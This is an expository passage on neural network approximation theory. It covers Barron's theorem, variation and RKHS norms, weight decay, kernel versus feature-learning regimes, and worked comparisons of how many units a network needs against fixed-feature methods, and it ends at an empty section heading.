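# Barron spaces, spectral bias and norm-based complexity as accounts of which functions neural networks learn efficiently

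## What it means for a network to learn a function efficiently

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Around 1990, mathematicians proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not establish how large the network must be, how many examples it needs or how long training takes, and all three vary greatly from one function to another.

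Three bodies of theory quantify how efficiently a network learns a function. The oldest dates to 1993, when the statistician Andrew Barron related the number of units a network needs to a norm of the target function, a single number that measures the function's size or complexity. Work on spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, concerns training speed. Gradient training tends to fit the slow, smooth parts of a target before its fast oscillations. Norm-based complexity measures use the size of a trained network's weights to bound how much worse it can do on new data than on the data it was trained on.

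### Three sources of error

Let d be the number of input variables, m the number of units, n the number of training examples and t the number of training steps. The training error is the network's average squared error on the n training examples, and the true error is its average squared error on new examples from the same distribution. A network learns a target function efficiently if it reaches a small true error with m, n and t growing no faster than a small power of d.

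Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, bounds the distance from the best achievable error by three terms:

excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation gap + optimisation error

The approximation error is the error that even the best network of the permitted size or norm has. The estimation gap is the largest difference between training error and true error over all permitted networks. It is counted twice, once for the trained network and once for the best one. The optimisation error is the amount by which the trained network's training error exceeds the lowest possible training error.

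Barron-type results address the first term by using a norm of the target function to bound how many units are enough to bring the approximation error below a chosen level. Norm-based complexity measures address the second term. Spectral-bias results address the third by giving the rate at which training removes each frequency from the remaining error.

The division isn't quite clean, because the same norm can help bound two of the terms. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, combine the first two terms into a bound of order ‖f*‖²/m + ‖f*‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where ‖f*‖ is a norm of the target f*. They call such a bound *a priori* because its norm depends only on the target. A bound computed from the trained weights is *a posteriori*. It can be evaluated after training, but it covers only the estimation gap.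 Neither kind of bound contains t. The a priori bound holds for a network that exactly minimises the training error plus a norm penalty, but it does not guarantee that a practical algorithm finds that network.

This gap is still mostly open. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, note that analyses built around a function class often assume exact minimisation, while analyses of training dynamics make their own assumptions about targets and data, so one cannot simply combine theorems of the two kinds. Their guarantees for all three terms at once apply to a special design of many small networks side by side, trained with a form of gradient descent that returns the weights to a permitted set after each step.

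A network with more weights than examples can usually fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways. All of these solutions have zero optimisation error, but some predict well on new inputs and others very badly. The inequality does not show which one training will reach. That depends on the algorithm and the starting point, and researchers call the resulting preference for some solutions over others implicit regularisation when no penalty term produces it.

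In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained two-layer networks of increasing width on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with no explicit penalty. Thirty-two units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider than that, although it should have risen if the number of units measured complexity. On smaller samples, they also randomised five percent of the labels to give the extra units noise to fit, and still saw no significant overfitting. They suggested that training leads to solutions of small norm, in which case complexity should be measured by norm rather than width.

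### The curse of dimensionality

Dividing each side of the unit cube into steps of 0.1 gives 10 cells on a line, 100 on a square, and 10^d in d dimensions. A method that needs an example or a parameter in every cell is already impractical with ten inputs, which give ten billion cells, and even a small 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs.

With m parameters, classical methods such as polynomials and truncated Fourier series typically reach an error of order m^(−α/d) on functions of d variables with α derivatives. For α = 1, an error of 0.1 therefore takes about 10^d parameters. Bach notes that learning an arbitrary function with bounded slope to within ε also takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) examples when d is two or more. This exponential growth in d is the curse of dimensionality, and the only way to avoid it is to assume something about the target function.

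We can estimate the average of a function over the cube by averaging its values at n random points, and the typical error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. Barron-type theory applies the same method to an average over units instead of an average over inputs.

### One formula, three norms

A two-layer network with ReLU units computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each unit is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other. The input weights w set the direction and steepness of the rise, the bias b shifts the boundary, and the output weight a scales the result. Now write each output weight as c/m. The sum becomes an average of m terms, and as m grows it can approach an average over a whole distribution ρ of units:

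f(x) = average over (c, w, b) drawn from ρ of c · max(0, w·x + b)

For example, no finite ReLU network computes the length of a vector x exactly in two or more dimensions, but E and colleagues write it, up to a constant factor, as the average of max(0, w·x) over Gaussian random w. If m units are drawn at random from ρ, the resulting finite network approximates f with an error of order 1/√m. Barron's theorem relies on this fact. The error can still depend on the dimension through the size of the weights c, w and b that the representation requires, which a norm can measure.

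To define the norms, use the fact that max(0, sz) = s·max(0, z) for positive s. The length of (w, b) can therefore move into the output weight, leaving every unit with (w, b) of length one. Fix some distribution τ spread over all these normalised units, and write p(w, b) for the weight that f places on each:

f(x) = ∫ p(w, b) max(0, w·x + b) dτ(w, b)

Many different choices of p give the same f. The **variation norm** of f is the smallest total absolute weight, ∫|p| dτ, over all of them, allowing limits in which p concentrates on single units. The **path norm** is the same total for one finite network, calculated by multiplying each unit's |a| by the length of its input weights and summing over units. Conventions differ on whether that length includes the bias. Adding two units that cancel, 5·max(0, x) and −5·max(0, x), leaves the function unchanged but raises the path norm by 10. A trained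 network's path norm is therefore only an upper bound on the variation norm of the function it computes.

The **RKHS norm** (reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm) uses the squared weight instead of the absolute weight, and is the square root of the smallest possible ∫p² dτ. It depends on τ, whereas the variation norm is the same for every τ that covers all units. Squaring also makes the mathematics far easier, because the function space is then determined by a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, and fitting data reduces to linear algebra.

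Even simple targets can have a large or infinite RKHS norm. Suppose p is 10,000 on a patch holding one ten-thousandth of τ and zero elsewhere. The mean of |p| is 1, but the root mean square is 100, and it grows without limit if the patch shrinks to a point while the mean stays at 1. Bach concludes that a single unit has variation norm at most one but in general no finite RKHS norm. Since a mean absolute value never exceeds a root mean square, the RKHS norm is at least as large as the variation norm, and every function with a finite RKHS norm also has a finite variation norm.

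The two spaces are more closely related than this suggests. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019) proves that the functions with finite variation norm are exactly those with finite RKHS norm for *some* distribution of features (the functions that the hidden units compute). A kernel method would therefore work for any of these functions if it were given the right kernel in advance. The right kernel depends on the target function, so the practical question is whether training can find it.

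### Gradient descent and weight decay

Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step it computes how a small change in each weight would change the training error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisier. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Because a and w multiply each other, the error is not a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed in general to reach the lowest error. Bach's infinite-width problem is convex, but his algorithm must find the best new unit at each step. For ReLU units this is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. A small variation norm therefore doesn't guarantee that training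 will take little computation, because the norm only describes how a function can be represented.

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the training error, so that each step also shrinks the weights slightly. It looks like a crude preference for small numbers. On a two-layer ReLU network it is equivalent to a penalty on the path norm, and two lines show why. For any unit and any s > 0:

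1. Replacing (a, w, b) by (a/s, sw, sb) leaves the function, and the product |a||w|, unchanged.
2. a² + |w|² ≥ 2|a||w|, with equality when |a| = |w|, which a suitable s always achieves.

A unit with a = 8 and |w| = 2 has a penalty of (64 + 4)/2 = 34 in units of λ. Rescaling both sizes to 4 leaves the unit's function unchanged but reduces the penalty to 16, which equals 8 × 2. At the minimum, the total penalty is therefore λ times the sum of |a||w| over the units. This assumes the biases are not penalised; if weight decay also applies to them, |w| becomes the length of (w, b). Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, trace an early version of the result to 1998. They add that a penalty on unsquared sizes tends to drive many units to exactly zero, whereas squared penalties in ordinary linear regression do not have this effect.

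Neyshabur and colleagues went further, showing that with more units than examples, the weight-decay problem has the same solutions as the infinite-width problem with a variation-norm penalty. This is the clearest link between the theories of approximation and training, but it concerns only minimisers and does not establish whether gradient descent reaches one. Part of the mechanism does operate during training. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under gradient flow with weight decay on all parameters, the imbalance between a² and the squared length of (w, b) shrinks by the factor e^(−2λt), whether or not the weights approach a minimiser.

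### Two regimes of training

In a very wide network with the usual random initialization, each unit's weights need to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. In this kernel regime, the features barely change, and the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The regime is attractive because theorems show that, if the network is wide enough, the training error falls exponentially at a rate set by the kernel's eigenvalues. E and colleagues nonetheless call the outcome "disappointing", because in the setting they analyse the trained network stays uniformly close to a model whose input weights are fixed at their random initial values. The RKHS norm then determines which functions can be learned efficiently, and a single unit in an unknown direction is not one of them. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) likewise cautions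 that such theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning.

In the other regime, feature learning, the input weights move and align with directions that matter for the target, so training in effect changes the kernel. E and colleagues illustrate the difference with a very simple target, a single ReLU unit of 19 inputs, and 200 examples. A network of 30 units at first behaved like the fixed-feature model, but then most units shrank to nearly zero, a few grew, and the error dropped further. A network of 2,000 units behaved like the fixed-feature model throughout. In a companion run with 20 inputs, the path norm of the solution jumped as the width approached the number of examples, and the test error rose with it. The effect of width depends on how the network is scaled. Under mean-field scaling, which divides the output by the width m and adjusts the step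 size to match, the test error hardly changed with width.

A network can also pass from one regime to the other. Xu and colleagues trained 200 units on four data points. The target was made of two units, and the initial weights were large enough for the kernel regime. The data-fitting part of the training objective reached its minimum within 447 passes through the data, while the units still pointed in all directions. Weight decay then shrank the units until about pass 16,000, and by pass 80,000 they had gathered into two tight groups, close to the two units of the target. Test error fell long after the data were fitted. The example is tiny, and the analysis rests on assumptions suggested by the experiments, but it shows weight decay changing the units' directions as well as their size.

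### "Spectral" and "Barron norm"

"Spectral" has three meanings in this literature. The spectral Barron norm of a target function is the integral of its Fourier magnitude, weighted by a power of frequency. Spectral bias is the tendency of training to fit low frequencies early. Both of these involve the Fourier transform. The matrix spectral norm, which is common in bounds for deep networks, is unrelated to frequency and is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

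"Barron norm" is more confusing, because papers on the same subject use it with different meanings. In *Time-Frequency Analysis for Neural Networks* (2025) it is a Fourier integral. In *Mean-Field Model for Two-Layer Neural Networks Trained with Consensus-Based Optimization* (2025), published a month earlier, it is the infinite-width ReLU quantity, which on a bounded domain is equivalent to the variation norm. The two differ by more than a constant. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) notes that Barron's original argument, for S-shaped units, controls the output weights while the hidden weights grow without limit. It is clearer to reserve "spectral Barron" for the Fourier quantities, as *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) also recommends. "Barron space" can then mean the functions with finite variation norm for ReLU units.

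If a function's Fourier integral weighted by the *square* of frequency is finite, so is its variation norm for ReLU units, a result that E and colleagues credit to Barron and Jason Klusowski. The converse is false, because a single ReLU unit with a kink inside the domain has a finite variation norm, but its integral is infinite.

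## A smooth bump and a triangular bump: how many units are needed

Barron's 1993 theorem bounds the number of units a network needs to approximate a smooth bump, the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2), where |x| is the length of an input with d coordinates. It gives no bound for a triangular bump, the single-input hat function max(0, 1 − |x|), although three ReLU units reproduce that function exactly.

### The smooth bump

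A Fourier representation writes a function as a mixture of waves:

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iω·x) dω

The wave with frequency vector ω varies along the direction of ω, and it oscillates faster the longer ω is. Its share of the mixture is |f̂(ω)|. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) weights each share by the length of the frequency and adds them up:

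C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

This is the first-order spectral Barron norm. The theorem concerns sigmoidal units, whose output goes from 0 to 1 as their input goes from −∞ to ∞. Take any function with finite C, any number of units m, and any probability distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r. Then some network with m sigmoidal units and a constant term has

mean squared error ≤ (2rC)²/m

The Fourier transform of the Gaussian bump is (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|ω|²/2), the density of a vector with d independent standard normal coordinates. C is therefore the mean length of such a vector. A mean length never exceeds the root-mean-square length, which is √d because each coordinate contributes 1 to the mean square, so C ≤ √d. With 100 inputs, C is about 9.98, very close to the bound of 10.

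On the unit ball with d = 100, the bound on the mean squared error is (2 × 1 × 10)²/m = 400/m. So 40,000 units guarantee a mean squared error of at most 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. Such a network has about 4.1 million parameters, whereas a grid with ten cells per side has 10^100 cells. In a note added in proof, Barron shifts the units' outputs to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. This halves their maximum size and the bound on the root-mean-square error, so 10,000 units are enough.

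These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The bump falls only from 1 at the centre of the unit ball to 0.61 at its edge, so the constant 0.80 is already within 0.20 of it everywhere. To include the whole descent to zero, we need a larger ball or a narrower bump. A bump of width s, exp(−|x|²/(2s²)), has all its frequencies multiplied by 1/s, which gives C ≤ √d/s. The number of units for a root-mean-square error of ε is then

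m = 4 r² d / (s² ε²)

For s = 0.1 on the unit ball, this is 4 million units instead of 40,000. The original bump on a ball of radius 10 needs the same number, because only the ratio r/s matters. If that ratio is √d, as it is here, the count grows quickly, as d², but not exponentially.

The bump can also have a different width sᵢ along each coordinate. Then C is at most the square root of the sum of 1/sᵢ², so adding inputs raises this bound only slightly if the function hardly varies along them. Barron extends this to a Gaussian function of a whole signal, an input with infinitely many coordinates. The corresponding sum is 1, so 400 units guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on the unit ball.

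### Why the bound holds

The proof turns waves into steps and steps into units, and then picks units at random.

1. **Average over waves.** Let θ(ω) be the phase of f̂(ω). Since f is real, f(x) − f(0) is the integral of |f̂(ω)| [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ]. Multiply and divide the integrand by |ω|/C. The weights |ω||f̂(ω)|/C add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over frequencies. Under this distribution, f(x) − f(0) is the average of the functions (C/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ]. Because of the division by |ω|, each has slope at most C, however high its frequency.

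2. **From waves to steps.** Each of these functions varies along one direction only, over a distance r on either side of the centre, where it is zero. A staircase with fine enough steps follows it as closely as we like. The step sizes on each side add up to at most slope times distance, which is rC, so the total is at most 2rC. Each wave is therefore a limit of weighted averages of single steps with heights between −2rC and 2rC.

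3. **From steps to units.** Large input weights make a sigmoidal unit so steep that it is nearly a step. The convex hull of a set of functions consists of all weighted averages of finitely many members, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the closed convex hull also includes their limits. So f − f(0) lies in the closed convex hull of units with output weights between −2rC and 2rC.

4. **Random sampling.** Barron credits this step to the mathematician Bernard Maurey. Choose a weighted average f* of units that is as close to f − f(0) as we like. Treat its weights as probabilities, draw m units independently and average them. The expected result is f*, and the expected squared error is the variance of one draw divided by m. For units with outputs between 0 and 1, this is at most (2rC)²/m. Since the error has this size on average, at least one draw does no worse, and that draw is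 the required network.

The dimension d enters the argument only through C. The last step proves that a good network exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Barron also gives a version, based on a theorem by Lee Jones, that adds one unit at a time and reaches the same bound if each new unit is close to the best available. Searching for such a unit is hard, as it is in Bach's algorithm, and Barron wrote that the result avoids the curse of dimensionality in accuracy but not in computation.

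ReLU units aren't sigmoidal because they grow without limit, but the difference of two can be. As Lee, Ge and colleagues note in *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017), max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is 0 for negative z and 1 for z above 1. ReLU networks therefore need at most twice as many units. A drawback of the third step is that steep units have large input weights. For the logistic unit, Barron shows that a scale factor of √m · ln m preserves the 1/√m rate. With 40,000 units, that factor is about 2,100.

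### What fixed basis functions cannot do

Polynomials, truncated Fourier series and networks with frozen input weights all combine m functions chosen before the target is known. Barron proved a lower bound for every such method. Whatever m functions we fix on the unit cube, some target with norm at most C has a root-mean-square error of at least

κ (C/d) m^(−1/d)

where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d, m or C.

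The proof uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector of d non-negative whole numbers. These waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero over the cube. The proof takes the 2m waves with the lowest frequencies and scales each to length one. The m fixed functions span a space of m dimensions, and the squared lengths of the 2m waves' projections onto that space add up to at most m. On average, then, at least half of a wave's squared length lies outside the space, so for at least one wave, any combination of the m functions has a squared error of at least one half.

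The missed wave belongs to the class if its norm is at most C, so its amplitude can be about C divided by its frequency. The number of waves below a given frequency grows roughly as the d-th power of that frequency. We can therefore find 2m waves with frequencies at most of order d·m^(1/d), so the missed wave still has an amplitude of order C/(d·m^(1/d)). This argument doesn't apply to a network, because its directions and frequencies can depend on the target.

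With 100 inputs, halving the lower bound on the error takes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many fixed functions, whereas halving a network's guaranteed error takes four times as many units. Networks have the better exponent in three or more dimensions.

This comparison concerns the worst target in the class, not the Gaussian bump, which a single fixed function represents perfectly if that function is the bump itself. The theorem shows that the worst-case error of fixed functions falls extremely slowly as m grows, but it doesn't show that they fail at an accuracy of 0.1. The proven value of κ is only about 0.005, so for d = 100 and C = 10 the theorem rules out only errors below about 0.0005.

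### The triangular bump

Write σ(z) for max(0, z). Lecture notes by Wu (2021), *The Barron space*, use the hat function as a counterexample to the Fourier criterion:

max(0, 1 − |x|) = σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x)

The triangular bump has slope 0 up to x = −1, slope 1 from x = −1 to x = 0, slope −1 from x = 0 to x = 1, and slope 0 after that. Three units, one for each kink, therefore fit it with zero error.

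The Fourier transform of the hat is (1 − cos ω)/(πω²). Multiplied by |ω|, it decays only like 1/|ω|, so the integral that defines C diverges, growing like (2/π) ln W as we include frequencies up to W.

That calculation is not quite enough, because Barron's theorem requires the Fourier representation to match f only inside the domain, and we may extend the function beyond it in any way that lowers C. Lee and colleagues' observation about gradients covers these extensions too. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave by iω, so a finite C means that the gradient has an integrable Fourier transform and is therefore continuous. The hat's slope jumps from 1 to −1 at x = 0, inside the domain, and no extension can change that. *Embedding Inequalities for Barron-type Spaces* (Wu, 2023) gives a full proof that the norm is infinite for every extension. The same reasoning applies to a single ReLU unit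 with its kink inside the domain.

An infinite spectral Barron norm therefore doesn't mean that a function is hard to approximate. The hat's norm diverges only logarithmically, so if we round the corners over a width of about 0.001, C becomes roughly 5 and Barron's theorem gives a usable bound for the rounded function. Still, requiring a finite norm excludes the network's own units, so it is a poor description of what the network can represent.

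### Direct and inverse theorems

The variation norm avoids the problem by measuring a function in terms of network units instead of waves. *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel and Xu, 2022) defines it, for any bounded set of building blocks, as the smallest c for which f/c lies in the closed convex hull of the blocks and their negatives. The third step of Barron's proof shows that a function with finite C has this property for sigmoidal units, and the definition starts from that property.

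On the interval from −1 to 1, the hat equals 1 − |x|, which we can write in at least two ways:

- σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x)
- σ(0·x + 1) − σ(x) − σ(−x)

If we measure a unit's size as |a|(|w| + |b|), the units in the first representation add up to 2 + 2 = 4 and those in the second add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The Barron norm is therefore at most 3, which is the bound in Wu's 2023 paper.

Maurey's sampling argument now gives the **direct approximation theorem** without any Fourier analysis. If f has variation norm V, some network with m units and total output weight at most V approximates f with root-mean-square error at most KV/√m. K is the largest root-mean-square size of any building block on the domain.

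The **inverse approximation theorem** states the converse. If networks with total weight at most M, and any number of units, come arbitrarily close to f, then f has variation norm at most M. Every such network lies in M times the closed convex hull, and a closed set contains its limits, so f lies there too. Wu's lecture notes prove a version for ReLU networks with bounded path norm. Together, the two theorems show that the variation space is exactly the set of functions that networks can approximate to any accuracy with bounded total weight. Barron's Fourier condition is sufficient for this kind of approximation but not necessary.

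The bound on the weights is essential. The two units in σ(kx) − σ(kx − 1) approximate a unit step to any root-mean-square accuracy if k is large enough, but their path norm is 2k, which grows without limit. The step has an infinite variation norm for ReLU units because it isn't continuous. A function with an infinite norm can therefore need very large weights but only a few units.

### How the spaces fit together

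The spectral Barron norm of order s is the integral of (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)|, minimised over all extensions of f beyond the domain. Siegel and Xu prove that this too is a variation norm, whose building blocks are waves divided by (1 + |ω|)^s. The Barron-type spaces therefore share one definition and differ in their building blocks, which can be steps, ReLU units or these scaled waves.

Barron and Klusowski's result leads from a finite spectral norm of order 2 to a finite Barron norm. Wu's 2023 paper adds an implication in the other direction:

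finite Barron norm ⇒ finite spectral norm of order 1 − δ, for every δ between 0 and 1

The constants in these inequalities don't depend on d. Neither implication can be improved in general, because the hat shows that δ cannot be zero, and a finite spectral norm of order below 2 does not guarantee a finite Barron norm. Barron's first-order condition is therefore the right one for step-like units, while ReLU units with controlled weights need the second-order condition. The Gaussian bump satisfies both conditions. Its second-order norm is at most (1 + √d)², or 121 for d = 100, so its Barron norm on the unit ball grows at most linearly in d.

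In *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), Siegel and Xu measure how much of the ReLU space the second-order Fourier condition excludes. They compare how accurately N bits can specify a function from each class, and find that the error falls faster by a factor of N^(−1/(2d)) for functions of bounded spectral norm. They conclude that the Fourier condition misses a significant part of the space, but the difference in the exponent shrinks toward zero as d grows.

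A more geometric description of the ReLU norm uses slopes instead of waves. With one input, the norm is comparable to the size of the function's value at the left end of the interval, plus the size of its slope there, plus the total change in slope across the interval. On the interval from −2 to 2, the hat's slope changes by 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4, which equals the sum of |a||w| over its three units.

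With several inputs, the kink of a ReLU unit runs along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The Radon transform replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes, labelled by their direction and offset. If we differentiate these integrals twice with respect to the offset and apply a filter that undoes the blurring from integration, every ReLU unit becomes a spike at its own hyperplane. The total weight of the spikes is the function's bounded variation in the Radon domain. Siegel and Xu prove that this quantity is equivalent to the variation norm, with constants that don't depend on d, if we can first add any linear function plus a constant. This condition is needed because a linear function has no kinks and so produces no spikes.

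All of this relies on a ReLU unit's output scaling with its input. Other common activations, such as tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), lack that property. In *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, Lu and Zhang (2026) therefore penalize each unit by φ(|w| + |b|), where φ is an increasing function that grows at least as fast as the activation. The spectral and ReLU spaces both fit this scheme. For sufficiently smooth activations, a faster-growing φ gives a space of smoother functions. The norm thus depends on the choice of φ as well as on the activation.

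### The sharp rates

Random sampling is a crude way to choose units, and one might expect careful placement to do much better than 1/√m. With few inputs it does. Siegel and Xu's 2021 paper settles the best possible exponents for functions of bounded variation norm:

| Method | Exponent of 1/m in the error | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of step units | 1/2 + 1/(2d) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
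| Network of ReLU units | 1/2 + 3/(2d) | 2 | 1 | 0.515 |
| Fixed functions, ReLU target class | 3/(2d) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Earlier work had proved that networks can reach the first two rates. The new result was that they cannot do better, even if we bound only the largest output weight instead of the total. For ReLU units, the exponents for adjustable and fixed functions differ by exactly 1/2, so adjusting the units improves the rate by a factor of √m in every dimension. For step units, the lower bound on fixed methods is m^(−1/(2d)), which is stronger than Barron's m^(−1/d) because the variation space for steps contains more functions than his Fourier class.

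In high dimension, it is hard to improve on Maurey's random draw. With 100 inputs, careful placement adds only 0.015 to the exponent, which reduces the error by 13 percent for 10,000 units. Even that gain is uncertain, because Wu warns in a 2023 paper that the constants in the sharper bound may grow exponentially with d.

Later work weakened the conditions on the target instead. For sigmoidal units, a spectral norm of order 1/2 is enough for the 1/√m rate. The bound in the first proof had a factor of 2^d, which Liao and Ming later removed for the root-mean-square error. *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Ming and Yu, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including the largest error over the cube, where the bound has an additional logarithmic factor.

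Their proof replaces Barron's single fine staircase with a sum of staircases at different scales. The coarse ones have few steps and the fine ones make only small corrections, so the proof samples the scale at random along with the frequency. For the hat function, the integrand now decays like |ω|^(−3/2), so the integral is finite and the function satisfies this weaker condition.

| Norm | Gaussian bump, d = 100, unit ball | Hat function | What a finite value guarantees |
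|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, order 1/2 | at most 3.3 | finite | error of order 1/√m with sigmoidal units |
| Spectral, order 1 | at most 11 | infinite | the same rate, with Barron's smaller constant |
| Spectral, order 2 | at most 121 | infinite | a finite Barron norm for ReLU units |
| Barron norm (ReLU) | at most of order d | at most 3 | error of order 1/√m with bounded total weight, and the converse |

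A weaker condition doesn't always give a smaller bound. For the Gaussian bump at the centre of a unit cube with d = 100 and an error of 0.1, Barron's original bound is about 640,000 units, while the explicit constant in the 2025 theorem gives about 21 million. The newer bound grows in proportion to d instead of d², but it only becomes the smaller of the two at several thousand inputs.

Depth matters more for rough targets. If the spectral norm is finite only up to some small order s, a network with L hidden layers of m units each reaches an error of order m^(−sL), as long as sL is at most 1/2. For s = 1/8, halving this bound takes 256 times as many units with one hidden layer, but only four times as many units per layer with four hidden layers.

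*Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, by Ma and Yang (2026), counts parameters instead of units. Deep ReLU networks with S nonzero parameters reach an error of order S^(−1/2 − s/d), up to logarithmic factors, for every positive s. The depth only has to grow like the square of log S. Ma and Yang also derive the matching rate in the number of training examples. The best earlier bound they cite for the largest error of shallow ReLU networks has the exponent 1/2 + (s − 1)/(d + 1) for moderate s above 1. Depth therefore improves the exponent only slightly in high dimension, for example from about 0.51 to 0.52 when s = 2 and d = 100.

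### How much dimension the constant hides

Papers often describe the 1/√m rate as dimension-independent because its exponent does not depend on d. But the number of units also depends on the norm, and Barron warned that C can easily be exponentially large in d.

A product of one-variable functions, f(x) = h(x₁)h(x₂)…h(x_d), shows how this happens. Let A be the integral of |ĥ|. The Fourier transform of the product is the product of the transforms, so the integral of |f̂| is A^d. The Gaussian bump is also such a product, but its transform is positive everywhere, so A = h(0) = 1 and A^d does not grow. If the transform of h changes sign and A is only 1.1, then C for 100 inputs is at least 1.1^99, or about 12,500, times its value for one input, unless a different extension beyond the domain lowers it. Barron's bound on the number of units contains the square of that factor.

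Some broad classes of functions have moderate constants. For functions with a positive Fourier transform, such as the Gaussian, C is at most √(f(0) · |∇²f(0)|), where ∇²f(0) is the sum of the d second derivatives at the peak. A decision tree of a suitable kind on d yes-or-no inputs has a constant of at most πd times its number of nodes. Sums, products and compositions of a few simple functions often have moderate constants too. Barron argued that many functions in science and engineering arise in this way, which is a plausible judgement about which targets occur in practice, not a theorem.

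Conventions can also change where the dimension d appears in a bound. Li and Lu (2024), in *Function and Derivative Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, tracked every factor of d on the unit cube. With the Barron norm, which adds up the absolute values of a unit's input weights, the constant in the 1/√m bound doesn't depend on d. With the variation norm, which uses the ordinary length of the weight vector, the constant for ReLU units is about 2√d, or 20 for 100 inputs. This factor arises because the cube's diagonal has length √d, so a unit whose weight vector has length one can take values of that order. The Barron norm of a function can be larger than its variation norm by a factor of order √d, so the first bound isn't necessarily better. Similarly, Liao and colleagues' bound on the largest error contains √d, although they call their prefactors dimension-free.

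A more serious objection is that the classical smoothness known to guarantee a finite C increases with the dimension. Barron shows that C is finite on every bounded domain if f has continuous partial derivatives of order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2. For 100 inputs, that order is 52. Ma and Yang cite a similar result in which passing from classical smoothness to spectral Barron smoothness requires d/2 additional derivatives. Even with that much smoothness, the norm may be enormous. The estimate behind Barron's result involves all partial derivatives of order 52, and a function of 100 variables has about 10^41 of them.

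Classical methods also benefit from smoothness. Their error is of order m^(−α/d), where α is the number of derivatives, so it matches Barron's rate of m^(−1/2) when α is d/2. One could therefore conclude that Barron's theory beats the curse of dimensionality only by assuming more smoothness as the dimension grows. Barron replies that classical expansions need exponentially many terms before this rate applies. A polynomial with degree up to 1 in each of 100 variables already has 2^100 coefficients.

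The objection also treats a sufficient condition as necessary. For example, the hat function max(0, 1 − |v·x|), where x is a 100-dimensional input and v is a unit vector, doesn't have a continuous first derivative. On the unit ball, the three units that represent 1 − |x| in one dimension still represent this function when v·x replaces x, and its Barron norm is at most 3 for every input dimension d.

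## A target that depends on a few of many inputs: learned features against fixed ones

The hat function keeps its small Barron norm in 100 dimensions because it varies along only one direction. The simplest target of this kind is a single ReLU unit, max(0, v·x), where v is an unknown vector of length one. Its variation norm is at most 1 for any number of inputs d, and a network with one unit represents it exactly. A fixed-feature method uses functions that don't depend on the data, so the same functions have to work for every possible v.

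To measure the error from using fixed functions, suppose there are 100 independent standard normal inputs and the fixed functions are all polynomials up to a given degree. For each v, we use the combination of these polynomials that best approximates the unit. The unit has a root-mean-square size of 0.71.

| Highest degree | Number of fixed functions | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.30 |
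| 2 | 5,151 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 4.6 million | 0.068 |
| 10 | 4.7 × 10^13 | 0.036 |

A rough fit needs relatively few fixed functions, but the kink means that every further improvement needs far more. Other fixed functions can't do much better. As v varies, the degree-4 part of the unit spreads almost evenly over a space with about 4.4 million dimensions, so a million fixed functions of any kind capture only about a quarter of that part on average.

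At a fixed accuracy, the number of fixed features needed therefore grows as a power of d, and the exponent rises as the accuracy tightens. The number becomes exponential in d if the error must shrink relative to the size of the unit as d grows. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved a theorem of this type in 2019. To approximate a ReLU unit whose weights may grow like a power of d to within a small constant error, a fixed-feature model needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large output weights.

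Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, cite this theorem and related work for the claim that kernel methods need at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples to approximate one unit to within ε. This rate describes the limit of very small ε. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the formula without its constant gives 10^100 samples, but 5,151 polynomials nearly reach that error.

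### Why the variation norm adapts to hidden directions

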